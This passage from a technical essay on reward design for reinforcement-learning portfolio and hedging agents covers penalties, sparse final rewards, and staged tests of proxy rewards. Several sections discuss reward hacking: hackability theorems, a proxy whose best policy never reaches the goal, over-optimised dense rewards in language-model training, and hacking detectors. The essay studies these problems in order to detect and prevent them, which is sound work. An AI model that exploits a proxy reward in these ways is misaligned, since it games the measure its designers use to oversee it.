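| C | 12% | 20% |

An investor who will accept a drawdown of at most 15% should choose B, but no penalty weight on drawdown makes B the best policy. B beats A only if the weight is below 0.43 and beats C only if it is above 0.63, so raising the weight switches the agent directly from C to A. For this investor, the designer needs a strict limit on drawdown instead of a penalty.

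The second reply is that penalties act as regularisation, meaning they discourage a model from fitting noise in its training data. An agent that has memorised past prices will tend to trade constantly and hold extreme positions, so penalising turnover or variance may make its policy work better on new data. Saidd makes a version of this argument, describing the extra terms as a way to regularise the policy while profit remains the main signal.

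On this argument, the penalty does cause shaping bias, but the reduction in overfitting outweighs it. If so, a penalised agent should score lower on the original metric in training and higher on new data. Saidd's r7 agent scored higher in training, which suggests that its reward was easier to learn from or that the result was luck, and the experiment had no test on new data. Karzanov and colleagues' agents with a drawdown limit also did better in training. In Wang and colleagues' tests on new data, the reward with all terms had a Sharpe ratio only 0.03 higher than the one without the CVaR penalty and volatility bonus, a difference of less than one standard error. Regularisation remains a plausible reason to add penalties, but these experiments provide little evidence that penalties reduce overfitting.

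## Rewarding only the end of the episode

A designer can avoid choosing penalties by rewarding the agent once, at the end of the episode, with the reported metric. This reward is not a proxy, so the shaping bias is zero. The metric can be anything a program can calculate from the record of a finished episode. The investor in the earlier example would accept a drawdown of at most 15%, and no penalty weight selected the right policy. A final reward can equal the return if the drawdown stays within that limit and zero otherwise. The three policies then score 4, 7 and 0, so the right policy scores highest.

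Discounting doesn't affect the ranking either, as long as all episodes have the same length n, because it multiplies every final reward by the same γⁿ⁻¹. But the final reward is as noisy as the earlier calculation showed, and if the metric depends on past returns, the agent still needs a record of them in its state.

Few experiments have compared sparse and dense rewards directly. Ratshikombo and Ghaziasgar (2026) trained trading agents on data from the FTSE, the British share index, changing only the reward, then tested them on other share indices. Rewards based on profit led to aggressive trading and more variable results, while risk-aware and sparse rewards led to steadier policies with better control of drawdown. Their conference abstract gives no figures. The steadiness is also hard to interpret, because an agent that has learned very little from a sparse reward may trade less.

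### Hedging without a daily valuation

A sparse reward is most attractive when nobody knows what the portfolio is worth before the end of the episode. For example, the seller of a call option receives a premium at the start and owes the payoff at expiry. To hedge, the seller trades the underlying asset so that gains on the asset offset the payoff. Calculating the seller's daily profit requires a daily value for the option. Listed shares have a market price every day, but many options rarely trade.

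Ding, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging with Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider three ways to get one. Real option prices are too scarce for training, in their view. A program that generates option prices along with asset prices has to meet strict conditions to keep the two consistent. A pricing formula requires assumptions about how the asset moves, and an agent trained on them may do badly in real markets. They therefore set the reward to zero until expiry and then to −P², where

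P = premium − payoff + trading gains − trading costs.

The first difficulty is not always decisive. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) follows a design by Mikkilä and Kanniainen, who trained an agent directly on S&P 500 option data.

A wrong valuation is also less harmful than the argument suggests, provided that the daily rewards telescope. Suppose the agent sells a call with a strike of 100 for a premium of 3, while the index is at 100, and holds half a unit of the index. The index closes at 104 on day 1 and at 103 on day 2, when the option expires and costs the seller 3. The final profit is 3 − 3 + 1.5 = 1.5, and its square is 2.25. The table shows the effect of two different valuations after day 1:

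| Value given to the option | Profit, day 1 | Profit, day 2 | Sum of squared daily profits | Total change in the square of profit so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 5.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 3.33 | 2.25 |

If the designer penalises each day's squared profit, the total penalty depends on the valuation, so a bad pricing model can change which policy is best. If the penalty is instead the daily change in the square of the profit so far, the total is the square of the final profit, which is 2.25 under either valuation. The valuation then acts as a shaping potential. A poor one may slow learning but does not change which policy is best, as long as the agent can observe its profit so far and does not discount future rewards.

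A designer can also avoid valuations by rewarding cash flows, which are recorded only when money changes hands. In the example, the agent receives 3 and pays 50 for its half unit of the index at the start, then sells it for 51.5 and pays out 3 at the end. The rewards are −47 and +48.5, which also sum to 1.5. But buying the index looks like a large loss until the agent learns that most of the money comes back. *Hedging using reinforcement learning* (2020) notes that the cash-flow version often can't be solved exactly without a market model. It also describes Q-learning as unstable on hedging problems and says it needs a lot of data.

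An influential earlier study by Cao, Chen, Hull and Poulos (2021) used two value estimates to track the mean and variance of hedging costs separately. According to Ding and colleagues, its strategy beat the standard hedge when trading was costly. They also cite its reward as an example of one that relies on a theoretical pricing model. Both studies concern hedging, which aims for a final profit close to zero rather than portfolio growth.

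### Carrying the final payoff backwards

With a single payment at expiry, the agent needs some way to judge its earlier trades. Ding and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation, which starts from the earlier one-step estimate, here called δₜ, and adds later estimates with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The program also trains the critic towards V(sₜ) + Aₜ, a target called the λ-return. This target is a weighted average of forecasts that use one, two, three or more days of actual rewards before relying on the critic.

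Take a four-day episode with a final reward of −4, λ = 0.9 and γ = 1, so that δ is the day's reward plus the change in the critic's prediction. The table compares an untrained critic, which predicts zero everywhere, with one that has learned to recognise a bad position after day 2:

| Day | Reward | Advantage, untrained critic | Trained critic's prediction | δ, trained critic | Advantage, trained critic |
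|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.92 | −2.0 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 0 | −3.24 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.91 |
| 3 | 0 | −3.60 | −3.5 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 4 | −4 | −4.00 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −0.50 |

With the untrained critic, the last action gets the most blame because it is closest to the payoff. The trained critic shifts the blame to day 2, when the prediction fell from −2 to −3.5. Day 1 still gets almost as much, although nothing went wrong then. A lower λ would reduce that error but make the estimates depend more on the critic.

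With λ = 0 and an untrained critic, the first round of training changes only the prediction for day 4. The payoff moves back one day per round, so it takes four rounds to reach day 1. With λ = 0.95, about 38% of the payoff reaches the first day of a 20-day option in the first round, but less than 0.001% reaches the first day of a 252-day portfolio episode. Success with one-month options is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work for a year-long portfolio.

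### What the hedging tests found

Ding and colleagues trained PPO agents in a simulated market, then tested them on real call options with at most a month to expiry. The options were on the Chinese CSI 300 index and the S&P 500, and the test data ran from January to June 2024. Before reinforcement learning, the agents learned to copy the implied delta hedge. Delta is the amount of the index that offsets a small change in the option's value, and implied delta comes from the Black–Scholes formula and the option's market price.

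The table gives the typical size of the final profit or loss, calculated as the square root of the average squared result, in index points and without trading costs:

| Strategy | CSI 300 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 23.0 | 13.2 |
| Implied delta hedge | 24.5 | 13.6 |
| Without the recurrent network | 24.7 | 19.7 |
| Without copying the hedge first | 26.0 | 30.1 |
| Ordinary PPO | 29.1 | 31.7 |

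The full method reduced the average squared error by 12% on Chinese options and 5% on American ones, compared with the implied delta hedge. These gains are modest, and the paper doesn't report variation between training runs. Many of the options covered the same weeks of index movements, so the test contained far fewer independent results than options.

The agents needed to copy the hedge first. Without this step, they did worse than the hedge itself, and more than twice as badly on the S&P 500. With trading costs of 0.04%, omitting it raised the error from 25.8 to 63.7 on Chinese options and from 25.0 to 41.3 on American ones. The sparse reward did not use the pricing formula, but the best agents still relied on the formula for their starting policy.

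Three other algorithms, including DDPG, had errors of 57 to 133 points. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the sparse reward. This is plausible for DDPG, which updates its value estimates one step at a time, so the payoff spreads slowly through the episode. But they didn't train any agents on a daily reward, so their results can't show whether a dense reward would have done better.

Another possible difficulty is that the final squared profit depends on the profit so far, which the state does not include. The state contains the index level relative to the strike, the time to expiry and the current holding. The full method's recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier states, which may help the agent estimate the profit so far.

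### A mean-variance target for final wealth

Huang, Jia and Zhou (2024), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, apply a final reward to a portfolio. They look for the policy with the lowest variance of final wealth x among those whose expected final wealth is a chosen target z. The variance causes the time inconsistency described earlier, so they replace the problem with minimising

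E[(x − w)²] − (w − z)²

for a fixed number w. The first term equals the variance plus (E[x] − w)². If expected wealth equals z, the two squares cancel and only the variance remains. For a given w, the agent therefore needs just one payment, −(x − w)², at the end. After each episode, the program lowers w if final wealth exceeded the target and raises it if wealth fell short.

In a market where expected returns and volatilities are constant, the best policy invests φ(w − x) in each stock, where x is current wealth and φ depends on the stock. Suppose there is one stock with an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 20%, cash earns nothing, and the target is a gain of 1.17% in a month. Then φ is 3.75 and w is about 1.255 times starting wealth. The agent starts with 96% of its wealth in the stock. It raises this share to 121% if wealth falls by 5%, and lowers it to 73% if wealth rises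 by 5%. Cvitanić and colleagues found that a manager who maximises the Sharpe ratio of final wealth also takes more risk after losses.

Knowing the form of the solution also makes the sparse reward much easier to learn from. Huang and colleagues build that form into the critic, leaving only two numbers to learn. The critic's formula equals the actual payoff at the end of the episode for any wealth, and changes in its prediction provide a signal at every step before then.

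The training objective does contain one dense term, a bonus for choosing actions at random. A small investor doesn't need to explore, but the method requires a random policy to calculate its gradient. Huang and colleagues prove that extra randomness doesn't change the mean of final wealth and cannot lower its variance, so they remove the randomness when the agent invests. The best values of φ and w don't depend on the size of the bonus, so the bonus causes no shaping bias in the final policy. Either too little or too much randomness in training makes the updates noisy.

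Their main theorem limits the algorithm's regret, which is its total shortfall from the best Sharpe ratio over N training episodes. The ratio here compares the mean and standard deviation of final wealth across possible outcomes. The expected regret is at most

C + C√(N (log N)ᵖ log log N),

where C and p don't depend on N. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks at roughly the rate of 1/√N, and halving the bound takes a little more than four times as many episodes. The theorem gives a rate of improvement, not the number of episodes needed for a good portfolio. It also assumes constant expected returns and volatilities and no trading costs. Each episode must bring new prices, but ten years of history contain only 120 separate months.

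To test the algorithm, Huang and colleagues drew ten stocks at random from 300 S&P 500 constituents and repeated this 100 times. They used data from 1990 to 2000 for initial training and from 2000 to 2020 for testing, with one-month episodes and monthly rebalancing. Compared with 13 alternatives, including an equally weighted portfolio, PPO and DDPG, the algorithm was consistently among the best, particularly in volatile and falling markets. In an August 2025 version of the paper, they tested a modified algorithm, but the newer tests use the one covered by the proof.

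The most informative comparison is with the classical continuous-time method, which has the same mean-variance objective but first estimates expected returns and covariances, then calculates the policy from them. The new algorithm outperformed it on every measure. This supports learning the policy directly from results, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of a final reward, because both methods have the same objective. The pool contained only stocks that remained listed from 1990 to 2020, which makes comparisons with the whole index too favourable. All 100 samples also covered the same market history.

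### Comparing whole portfolios without a critic

Another approach scores several complete results and compares them with one another. *AllocFlow* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train an agent that trades cryptocurrency futures. Every hour, the agent chooses long and short positions in the 20 most heavily traded contracts. It first learns to imitate an existing strategy, and reinforcement learning then refines what it has learned.

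For each moment in the training data, the agent proposes eight portfolios. The program scales them to the same total size, holds each one fixed for the next 24 hours, and calculates the Sharpe ratio of its hourly returns. The reward therefore covers one day rather than the whole trading period. It also follows a single decision, so there is no need to work out which of many trades caused the result.

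The group's average score replaces the critic. If four portfolios score 6, 2, −1 and −3, their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 3.39. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.47, 0.29, −0.59 and −1.18. If favourable prices had raised every score by 10, the advantages would be the same.

The comparison is still noisy because the portfolios hold different assets. An annualised Sharpe ratio measured over 24 hourly returns has a standard error of about 19, so the agent has to average over very many moments. The one-day reward also differs from the metric for the 14-month test. It gives every day's ratio equal weight, ignores day-to-day changes in the portfolio's size, and leaves out fees.

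Wang and colleagues tested several versions of the reward, with results after fees from November 2024 to December 2025. The Calmar ratio is annual return divided by maximum drawdown, and turnover is the average daily amount traded as a multiple of capital:

| Reward for the 24 hours | Annual return | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio | Calmar ratio | Daily turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 27.8% | 29.1% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
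| Sharpe ratio | 51.4% | 12.8% | 2.19 | 4.04 | 1.98 |
| Cumulative return | 60.6% | 16.8% | 2.15 | 3.61 | 1.66 |
| Mean return | 58.4% | 17.2% | 2.05 | 3.40 | 1.61 |
| Risk-adjusted return | −10.6% | 28.6% | −0.48 | −0.37 | 2.07 |

The Sharpe reward produced the smallest drawdown, while the cumulative-return reward earned the most. Their test Sharpe ratios differed by 0.04, less than the standard deviation of 0.09 across five training runs with the Sharpe reward. The rewards for cumulative and mean return should rank portfolios almost identically over 24 hours, and standardising the scores removes the difference in scale. The gap between their Calmar ratios, 3.61 and 3.40, therefore probably reflects luck in training more than the choice of reward. The gap between 4.04 and 3.61 is only about twice as large.

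Agents trained with three of the four rewards nevertheless did much better than imitation alone. The agent trained on the Sharpe ratio also beat the strategy it had imitated, which had a Calmar ratio of 1.73. This agent achieved a Sharpe ratio of 2.06 over six further months of 2026 without retraining.

Fees would seem an obvious addition to the reward. At 0.05% per trade, the turnover of 1.98 costs about 36% of capital a year. But including fees in the reward made the deployed results worse:

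| Change | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio | Calmar ratio | Daily turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Sharpe reward | 12.8% | 2.19 | 4.04 | 1.98 |
| Fees included in the reward | 26.0% | 1.37 | 1.98 | 1.30 |
| Reward scaled by portfolio size | 18.1% | 1.76 | 2.76 | 2.07 |
| Current holdings added to the state | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.59 | 1.38 |

Each change had only one training run, but the fall in the Sharpe ratio from 2.19 to 1.37 is many times the variation seen with the original reward. One likely cause is that the agent's input didn't include the holdings that the program used to calculate the fee. The reward also deducted the fee for one change of portfolio followed by a 24-hour hold, whereas the deployed agent could trade again an hour later. Adding fees therefore made the formula look more like the metric without reproducing how the agent would trade. Giving the agent its current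 holdings reduced turnover by almost a third without lowering the Calmar ratio.

As in the hedging study, the agent needed a good start. When Wang and colleagues omitted imitation, the agent lost 75% a year. They explain that the returns of random portfolios differ mostly by luck, so the agent learns very little from comparing them.

### Differentiating the final metric

A designer doesn't always need to estimate which actions affected the final result. If a program can calculate how each action changes each return, it can differentiate the metric through the whole episode. For the Sharpe ratio S over n days, the effect of a small change in one day's return is

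(1 − Sz)/(nσ),

where σ is the standard deviation and z is the number of standard deviations by which that day's return exceeds the mean. With returns of 1%, 3%, 1% and 3%, S is 2 and σ is 1%. Raising either 1% return by 0.1 points increases S by about 0.075, while raising either 3% return by the same amount lowers it by about 0.025. The program multiplies these effects by the effect of the portfolio weights on each return, and of the network's settings on the weights. The metric arrives only at the end, but every action receives its exact share of credit for that price history, without a critic or a proxy reward.

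*Deep Hedging* (Buehler, Gonon and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework for hedging with trading costs and other market frictions. In a simulated market with changing volatility, the framework outperformed the standard hedge, which assumes a market without frictions. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) classifies the method as reinforcement learning because it learns a policy from complete episodes, although it has no value function and no explicit exploration. *Reinforcement Learning and Deep Stochastic Optimal Control for Final Quadratic Hedging* (2024) uses both conventional reinforcement learning and the kind of optimisation used in deep hedging to reduce the variance of the final profit or loss.

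Direct differentiation requires known rules for costs and either a simulator or recorded prices that the agent's trades would not have changed. *Hedging using reinforcement learning* recommends gradient-based optimisation when a market model is available, because it is stable and needs less data. The method doesn't work directly when positions must be whole numbers of contracts, since a tiny change in the desired position usually leaves the actual position the same. It also can't account for the effect of a large order on prices unless the simulator includes that effect. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO need only the final score, so they can still be used in these cases.

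Exact gradients can produce a worse policy than group comparisons. Wang and colleagues started from the same imitation policy and differentiated the 24-hour Sharpe ratio directly. The best Calmar ratio across four settings was 1.74, compared with 4.04 for group comparisons. They argue that each gradient is based on one realised price path and pushes the portfolio towards whichever positions happened to do well on it. In the two settings with the greatest weight on the Sharpe reward, daily turnover rose to 3.59 and 4.50. Group comparisons use the same price paths, but they standardise the scores and limit extreme advantages, so an unusual day has less influence. The best of the four direct runs used the highest learning rate, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap.

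## Testing whether a per-step reward serves the reported metric

Adding fees to AllocFlow's reward brought the formula closer to the reported metric, yet the deployed results got worse. Reading a formula is therefore not enough to tell whether a reward serves its purpose. A designer can test a per-step reward in five stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. Replay recorded episodes and check that the rewards add up as the derivation claims.
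2. List the policies available in a small artificial market and compare their proxy scores with their metric scores.
3. Train agents on each candidate reward and score every agent on every metric.
4. Plot the proxy and the metric as training proceeds.
5. Repeat the comparison on market data that played no part in the design.

Stages 1 and 2 involve no learning, so any disagreement found in them comes from the reward. After training, disagreement can also come from failures of the algorithm and, on new data, from overfitting or market change.

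### Adding up recorded rewards

If per-step rewards are meant to telescope to the reported metric, a program can check this by replaying recorded episodes and subtracting each episode's metric from the sum of its rewards. The difference should be the same in every episode, apart from rounding. When the rewards are daily log returns and the metric is the log of final wealth, the difference is minus the log of starting wealth.

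The sum has to use the agent's discount factor. Suppose one portfolio gains 10% on day 1 and nothing on day 2, while another gains nothing on day 1 and 10% on day 2. Both finish with the same wealth, but with γ = 0.99 their total rewards are 0.0953 and 0.0944, so the check fails. The recorded episodes should also include heavy trading, deep losses and early endings, because errors in fees or final payments may not appear in episodes without these events.

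The differential Sharpe ratio approximates the change in the moving Sharpe ratio divided by the adaptation rate η, so the check compares it with the exact change at a very small η. With A = 1, B = 2 and a return of 3%, the formula gives 0.50. Recomputing the moving ratio with η = 0.001 gives a change of about 0.0005, or 0.50 after dividing by η. The formula gives 7.5 if the minus sign is replaced with a plus, as in Filos's thesis. Checking his program this way would take a few lines of code and would show whether it had the error or only the text did.

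A reward can fail this check and still be sound. Wong and Campajola's reward, for example, matches the final score only on average, because they removed the price surprises. If a reward fails, the designer has to find another way to show that it agrees with the metric. If an undiscounted reward passes and the metric is an average over episodes, the reward has no shaping bias, and the later stages only have to test learning and performance on new data.

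### Three strategies over two steps

A program can calculate every policy's scores exactly in a market with known probabilities, but the market has to be very small because the number of policies grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose prices rise or fall at each step and the agent chooses between shares and cash. Over two steps, an agent that remembers past price moves makes one decision at step 1 and one at step 2 for each case, a rise or a fall, which gives 2³ = 8 deterministic policies. Three steps give 128 policies, and five give about 2 billion.

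Three strategies are enough to show what to calculate. Each has a standard deviation of 1% per step, but they differ in their mean return and in the correlation between the two steps. The metric is the mean of the two-step total divided by its standard deviation:

| Strategy | Mean per step | Correlation between steps | Mean of total | Deviation of total | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12% | +0.5 | 0.24% | 1.73% | 0.139 |
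| B | 0.10% | −0.5 | 0.20% | 1.00% | 0.200 |
| C | 0.08% | 0 | 0.16% | 1.41% | 0.113 |

Suppose the proxy is the mean return per step minus a multiple of the variance per step. All three strategies have the same variance per step, so the proxy ranks them by mean return for any multiple. Its order, A, B, C, differs from the metric's order, B, A, C, because the proxy omits the correlation between steps.

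Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. If d is the difference between a strategy's two ranks, and there are n strategies, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(n(n² − 1)).

Here that is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. The proxy's favourite, A, scores 0.139 against a best possible 0.200, a loss of 31%.

The loss from choosing the strategy that ranks first on the proxy matters more than the rank correlation, because a designer can raise the correlation simply by testing more bad strategies. If the designer adds seven poor strategies that rank below C in the same order on both the proxy and the metric, the correlation rises to 0.99, but A still ranks first on the proxy and choosing it still loses 31%.

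Enumeration also makes it quick to test a fix for the proxy. If the proxy instead penalizes the variance of the total, with returns in percent and a penalty weight between 0.02 and 0.08, it ranks all three strategies in the same order as the metric. Simulation would be much slower, since each strategy would need about 2,100 episodes to separate A from B by two standard errors.

### What a list of policies cannot prove

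A proxy can pass on every policy in a list and still fail on policies outside it. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. The robot has eight fixed plans, and the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of any two. A proxy that counts only the attic would fail, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

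Even the better proxy ranks some plans wrongly once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans all three rooms with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. Its average score is 0.8 on the proxy and 1.2 on the owner's scale. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so it is the better plan on the proxy but the worse one on the owner's scale.

The same method works against almost any proxy. For any policy X, some mixture of the best and worst policies has the same score as X on the metric. If the mixture and X have different proxy scores, a slight change in the mixture's proportions produces a pair that the proxy and the metric rank in opposite orders. This reasoning underlies the earlier theorem that only a constant or order-preserving proxy is unhackable.

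The argument assumes the agent can pick a plan at random at the start and remember it, but the theorem also covers agents without such memory. Besides linearity, the theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable. The result holds for any set of policies that contains an open region, which roughly means a policy and all policies with slightly different action probabilities. Limiting the agent to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not avoid the problem.

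The mixing argument requires only that a mixture's score be the average of its parts' scores, which is a weaker condition than linearity. It can therefore cover the expected per-episode Sharpe ratio, but not the pooled ratio.

The exception for finite lists of policies also has a condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of that theorem, which requires that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not lie on a single line. The visit counts do lie on a line when a designer compares policies that differ only in the fixed probability of holding shares each day, in a market that their trades do not affect. Any two rewards of the standard kind then produce the same ranking or exactly opposite rankings, unless one of them scores all the policies equally, so the test could not detect partial disagreement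 between the rewards.

Nearly every proxy is hackable in this strict sense, so a designer also needs to know how much harm a given proxy does. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and calls the proxy hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. For the three strategies, the result depends on which one is the reference. Moving to A, which the proxy ranks highest, raises the metric from 0.113 to 0.139 if the reference is C, but lowers it from 0.200 to 0.139 if the reference is B. For a portfolio, the natural reference is the investor's current strategy or an equally weighted portfolio.

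### Paying for the means instead of the end

A small error in the reward can sometimes cause the largest possible loss. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* for a task with three states. The agent usually waits in a common state with a reward of 0. At each step it has a small chance ε of moving to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can either stay or continue to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

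Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on needs 102 steps per cycle on average and earns (100 − 1)/102, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer sets the reward for the intermediate state to 5 because that state leads to the goal. Under this proxy, the same agent earns 105/102, or 1.03 per step, but an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy under the proxy therefore never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

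Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV*,

where r is the true reward, V* is the value of future rewards from each state under the best policy, and β is between 0 and 1. Their theorem states that for any fixed minimum β, however small, the proxy's best policy is the worst possible one when M is large enough and ε small enough.

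The same V* is safe to use as a shaping potential because shaping adds only the change in V* to the reward at each step, whereas the conflated reward adds V* itself again every time.

A portfolio agent could face a similar trap. Cash earns little, but it lets a fund buy cheaply after a crash. If the designer adds a daily reward for holding cash, the agent may keep holding it after the crash instead of buying, to keep collecting that reward. Marklund and colleagues expect this problem where high rewards are rare and the agent can remain in a valuable state that gives little reward. Their theorem covers only the three-state task with an infinite horizon and average reward, and they consider their exact definition of conflation too restrictive for real settings. A designer can still build such a trap into the small market at stage 2 and test whether an agent trained on the proxy falls into it.

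### Scoring every agent on every metric

At stage 3, the designer trains agents on each candidate reward and evaluates all of them on all the rewards and metrics. Scoring an agent on the rewards it did not train on helps to separate a bad reward from bad learning. Suppose that one agent trains on the metric and finds strategy B, while another trains on the proxy. The table leaves out the variance charge, which is the same for all three strategies:

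| Strategy found by training on the proxy | Its proxy score | B's proxy score | Its metric score | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.139 | Shaping bias |
| C | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.113 | The agent failed to maximise the proxy |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.200 | None yet, but a better algorithm would find A |

In the second row, better training would raise the metric only to A's 0.139, so the reward needs attention too. The third row shows why a good score alone doesn't prove that a reward is sound.

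The comparison has to be fair to each reward. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, show how much the setup of a comparison can matter. They trained small language models to solve mathematics problems with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem. The standard reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. To compute their dense reward, they divided each solution into six segments and had the model continue several times from each dividing point. The share of correct continuations estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment's reward is the change in that estimate over the segment.

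On one model, the dense reward led by 1.5 percentage points with equal numbers of updates. With equal amounts of generated text, it trailed by 14.3 points, because the continuations used 91% of the text and allowed only 50 updates instead of 584. With equal training time, it trailed by 7.8 points.

Such a reversal is less likely for most portfolio rewards, since a log return takes very little computation. It could matter for a reward that simulates a future holding period for every proposed portfolio.

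Unequal tuning is a more general danger. Singh and colleagues found that training one model on problems of suitable difficulty raised its accuracy by 1.7 points. In a separate comparison, doubling the standard method's learning rate improved it by 1.9 points and left it level with the new method. If a portfolio study tunes its settings for one reward and reuses them for another, a gain from tuning can look like an effect of the reward. The designer should first bring the rewards to a similar scale, then give each the same number of tuning trials. Scale matters because multiplying every reward by 100 severely damaged PPO's results in the broker game.

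### Correlations that disappear in training

At stage 4, the designer saves a copy of the agent, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and evaluates each one on both the proxy and the metric. If the metric falls on the training data while the proxy rises, that suggests a problem with the reward. A high correlation between the two is harder to interpret because it can depend on which checkpoints the designer compares.

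Lehuger and Henon-Just (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Reinforcement Learning for 2D Irregular Nesting*, trained PPO agents to pack irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. Their metric is the share of the rectangle filled by the best arrangement found in a million episodes. This is too expensive to calculate throughout training, so they tried the best arrangement in a single episode as a proxy:

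| Checkpoints compared | Correlation between proxy and metric |
|---|---|
| Within each of three runs trained on step-by-step changes in the filled share | 0.99, 0.99, 0.91 |
| All three runs pooled | 0.83 |
| Within a run trained on the proxy itself | −0.33 |

The proxy therefore worked well for choosing the best checkpoint within a run but was less reliable for comparing runs. For example, suppose one run has proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 and metric scores of 4, 5 and 6, while another has proxy scores of 3, 4 and 5 and metric scores of 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1 within each run but −0.2 when the runs are pooled.

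The relationship no longer held once an agent was trained on the proxy. That agent filled 80.63% of the rectangle, compared with 81.18% for the agent trained on step-by-step changes. The researchers repeated the search with three random seeds for each trained agent, but this doesn't measure variation between training runs, which may account for part of the gap. The change in correlation matters more for portfolio studies, where a validation score that reliably picks the best checkpoint may still be a poor training reward.

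Some tests compare gradients instead of scores. A gradient gives the change in the policy's parameters that raises a score fastest. Researchers usually measure how well two gradients agree by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Singh and colleagues measured this cosine for the part of the dense reward's update that reweighting whole solutions could not produce. When they gave the dense reward a large weight, the cosine stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 throughout training, while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%.

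An update in the right direction can still lower the score if the step is too large. For example, if the score is −(x − 1)² and the policy is at x = 0, increasing x is the right direction, but a step of 3 lowers the score from −1 to −4. In the experiment, the model's choices became much more random and moved about 30 times as far from the original model, on a standard measure, as with a small weight. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimising the dense reward.

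They also tried a measure called efficiency, which accounts for noise in the update. For each amount of generated text, it ranked three versions of the dense reward in the same order as training did. But its predictions of final accuracy were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for all five rewards they checked, an error as large as the gains they hoped to detect. The measure describes a single step from the initial model, and the model changes over the many steps of training. Gradient tests of portfolio rewards can likewise help to decide which rewards to train with first, but they can't replace the training or show whether the critic can rank actions, which requires a separate test.

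Reward hacking can also be detected automatically. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) calculates the correlation between proxy and true reward over windows of 50 steps and raises an alarm if it falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. Experts labelled only 2,156 of the study's 15,247 episodes. Agreement among the study's own detectors determined the other labels, so its broader figures on how often hacking occurs are weak evidence. The method also needs a true reward at every step, which the Sharpe ratio does not provide, so a portfolio designer would have to compare whole episodes or checkpoints instead.

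### Episodes with a high proxy and a poor result

Averages can hide individual episodes in which an agent earns a high proxy score and still fails. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, looked for such episodes among agents that carry out tasks on artificial websites. Their program checks how many of a task's conditions the agent has met and turns this into a progress score between 0 and 1. They compared final progress with actual success in four ways:

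- Spearman correlation is the rank correlation between progress and success.
- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher progress score than a randomly chosen failure.
- Calibration error measures how far the progress score is from the observed success rate. If it is zero, 70% of episodes with a score of 0.7 succeed.
- The high-progress failure rate is the share of episodes with progress above 0.8 that still fail.

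AUROC, Spearman correlation and calibration error can each look good when the proxy is poor. Suppose 50 episodes succeed with progress scores between 0.5 and 0.8, 49 fail with lower scores, and one fails with a score of 0.95. The AUROC is 49/50, or 0.98, and the Spearman correlation is also high. But the only episode with a score above 0.8 is a failure, so the high-progress failure rate is 100%, and an agent that maximises progress would learn to repeat that episode. Calibration error can be zero even when the score doesn't help to distinguish success from failure, as happens if every episode gets a score of 0.5 and half of them succeed.

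The high-progress failure rate can also miss flaws in a reward. Zhang and colleagues measured it on partly trained agents, which may not yet have learned to exploit the reward. Their progress score did better on these tests than a score for visible activity or one assigned by a language model, but the designer should repeat the measurement as the agents improve.

The formula can reward a policy that never completes the task more than one that sometimes does. The agent receives 1 for completing the task, plus half of every change in progress, minus small penalties. Without discounting, the progress rewards add up to half the final progress, because the program never resets the final potential to zero. Ignoring the penalties, a policy that always reaches 90% progress but never succeeds earns 0.45, while one that succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30.

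Even so, without further training, agents trained on the dense reward completed 3.9 to 6.9 percentage points more tasks on three outside benchmarks than agents rewarded only for success. A proxy reward that ranks some policies wrongly can still help an imperfect algorithm find better policies.

A portfolio designer can adapt the failure rate by taking the 10% of episodes with the highest proxy scores and calculating the share that do worse on the reported metric than an equally weighted portfolio. These episodes are also the ones to inspect by hand.

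### How much one test period can show

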